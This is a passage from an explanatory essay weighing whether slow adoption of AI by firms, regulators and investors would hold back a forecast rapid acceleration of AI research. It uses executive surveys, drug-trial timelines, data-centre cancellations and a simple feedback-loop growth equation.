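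An AI company has fewer obstacles to adopting its own models. It doesn't have to negotiate a contract with a supplier or persuade a regulator to approve a coding tool, and its employees can change the model when it doesn't suit their work. Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about 15 months. Writing code is only one part of research, but the increase shows how quickly a single company can adopt AI.

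Slow adoption would delay the scenario's first stage only if similar obstacles existed inside AI companies. These companies might hesitate to let AI control training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, much as hospitals hesitate to rely on it for diagnosis. Evidence for this would be projects where AI could do the work but managers insisted on keeping people in charge. Narayanan also makes a different argument, that a need for real-world data could make AI research depend on adoption.

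### What executives can't see

Statistics on jobs and productivity have the same limitation. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

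The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Yotzov and colleagues report that employees instead expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Another survey of executives, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found little sign of an overall fall in employment in the near term, though larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable to AI.

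These findings are good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed most firms, and they support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technology spreads. But they provide almost no evidence about research at leading AI companies. If one of 6,000 equally large firms doubled its productivity and the others didn't change, the average would rise by less than 0.02%, which no survey could detect.

NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* also reports survey responses from only one period, November 2025 to January 2026. A later survey might find much larger effects, but even that wouldn't show whether AI research had accelerated, because the effects could come from ordinary firms finding uses for models that had existed for years.

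### Factories, trials and consent

People who expect a fast takeoff can make the opposite mistake of concluding that if OpenBrain produced superintelligence within a year, the rest of the world would change as quickly. The speed-ups in the forecast apply to research on algorithms. Building a factory, testing a medicine or getting permission for a power station involves different steps, and each would need its own estimate.

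Suppose that researchers need four years to find a promising drug and seven more to test it in people. If AI found the drug instantly, patients would still wait seven years. Better predictions might allow smaller trials or rule out drugs that would fail, but some effects take time to appear in the human body. Transformer gives the extreme example of an AI that has to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. It reports that people on both sides, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, mostly agree about such delays.

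People can also refuse to cooperate. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, $85 billion worth of data centre projects in the United States have been cancelled over three years. They warn that politics could stop a technically possible acceleration, and point out that the Trump administration became less hands-off after Anthropic's Mythos model. Unlike slow adoption by hospitals, government intervention could affect the research itself if it limited the chips or models an AI company could use internally.

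However, an attacker can use AI against people who haven't adopted it. In the scenario, American officials are most interested in the AI's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and thousands of copies can search for them at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect slow change in medicine or law than to rule out sudden harm.

### How slow adoption could slow research

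Adoption can affect AI research through money. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more, and the earnings pay for compute and data that make AI more capable still. The loop can run through the whole economy or through a single company's revenue.

The simple growth equation can show when this matters. Take the case from earlier in which λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, so that r is 0.67 and software progress slows down on its own. Let y be the percentage by which a company's research budget grows when its AI becomes 1% more capable. Assume that compute grows in proportion to the budget, and that extra training compute improves AI as much as an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, the strengths of three feedback loops then have to add up to more than 1:

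0.67 + y + 0.67y > 1

The first term is the software loop. The second represents spending on larger training runs, and the third represents spending on running more automated researchers. Progress accelerates if y is above 0.2. With y at 0.3, the total is 1.17. If customers adopt AI so slowly that y is only 0.1, the total falls to 0.83 and progress slows.

Slow adoption can therefore prevent an acceleration, but only when the software loop is too weak to sustain one by itself. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the software loop alone has a strength of 1.5, so research would accelerate even if y were zero, though more money would still speed it up. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop because money passes through more steps before it improves AI.

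Revenue is also only part of the value AI creates. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would accept to give up chatbots. Judging by their answers, the benefit to users was substantially greater than AI companies' revenue. So AI could be very useful without earning its developers enough to pay for more chips.

### When investors pay instead

Investors currently provide most of the money that leading AI companies spend. The companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and total AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. As long as investors are willing to cover the gap between revenue and spending, disappointing sales don't have to slow research. How much more investors will provide when AI improves may depend on the customers they expect a company to have in five years rather than the ones it has now.

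The AI industry can't rely on money from investors instead of customers forever. If its annual investment, already close to $1 trillion, tripled every year, it would reach $27 trillion after three years, most of what the US economy produces in a year. Long before then, AI would have to contribute a great deal to the wider economy, or investment would have to grow more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues list running "out of GDP" among the best arguments against an acceleration.

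Slow adoption is therefore a weak argument against a one-year takeoff, though a much better one against a takeoff that needs ten years of growing investment. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast already assumes no growth in training compute, so OpenBrain would need only enough money to keep its existing chips running for about a year. If automating research took much longer than they expect, the company would depend more on customers.

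Lambert doubts that AI companies will give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of compute, because customers need the same chips. He suggests watching whether the share of compute that goes to research falls, since a company that could speed up its research dramatically should want to give it more. Quick adoption could slow research at first by diverting chips to customers, then speed it up later as revenue pays for new chips.

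Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project also uses revenue to forecast when AI will automate coding. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption lags far behind capability, such a forecast could be too late, because an AI company would have AI that can automate coding well before its customers were paying for it.

Better data on funding would show how much AI research depends on adoption. Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of how a company's cost of raising money changes as its AI improves. A period when models improved quickly but sales disappointed would be a useful test. If companies could still raise money cheaply and kept expanding their research, slow adoption would not yet be holding AI progress back.
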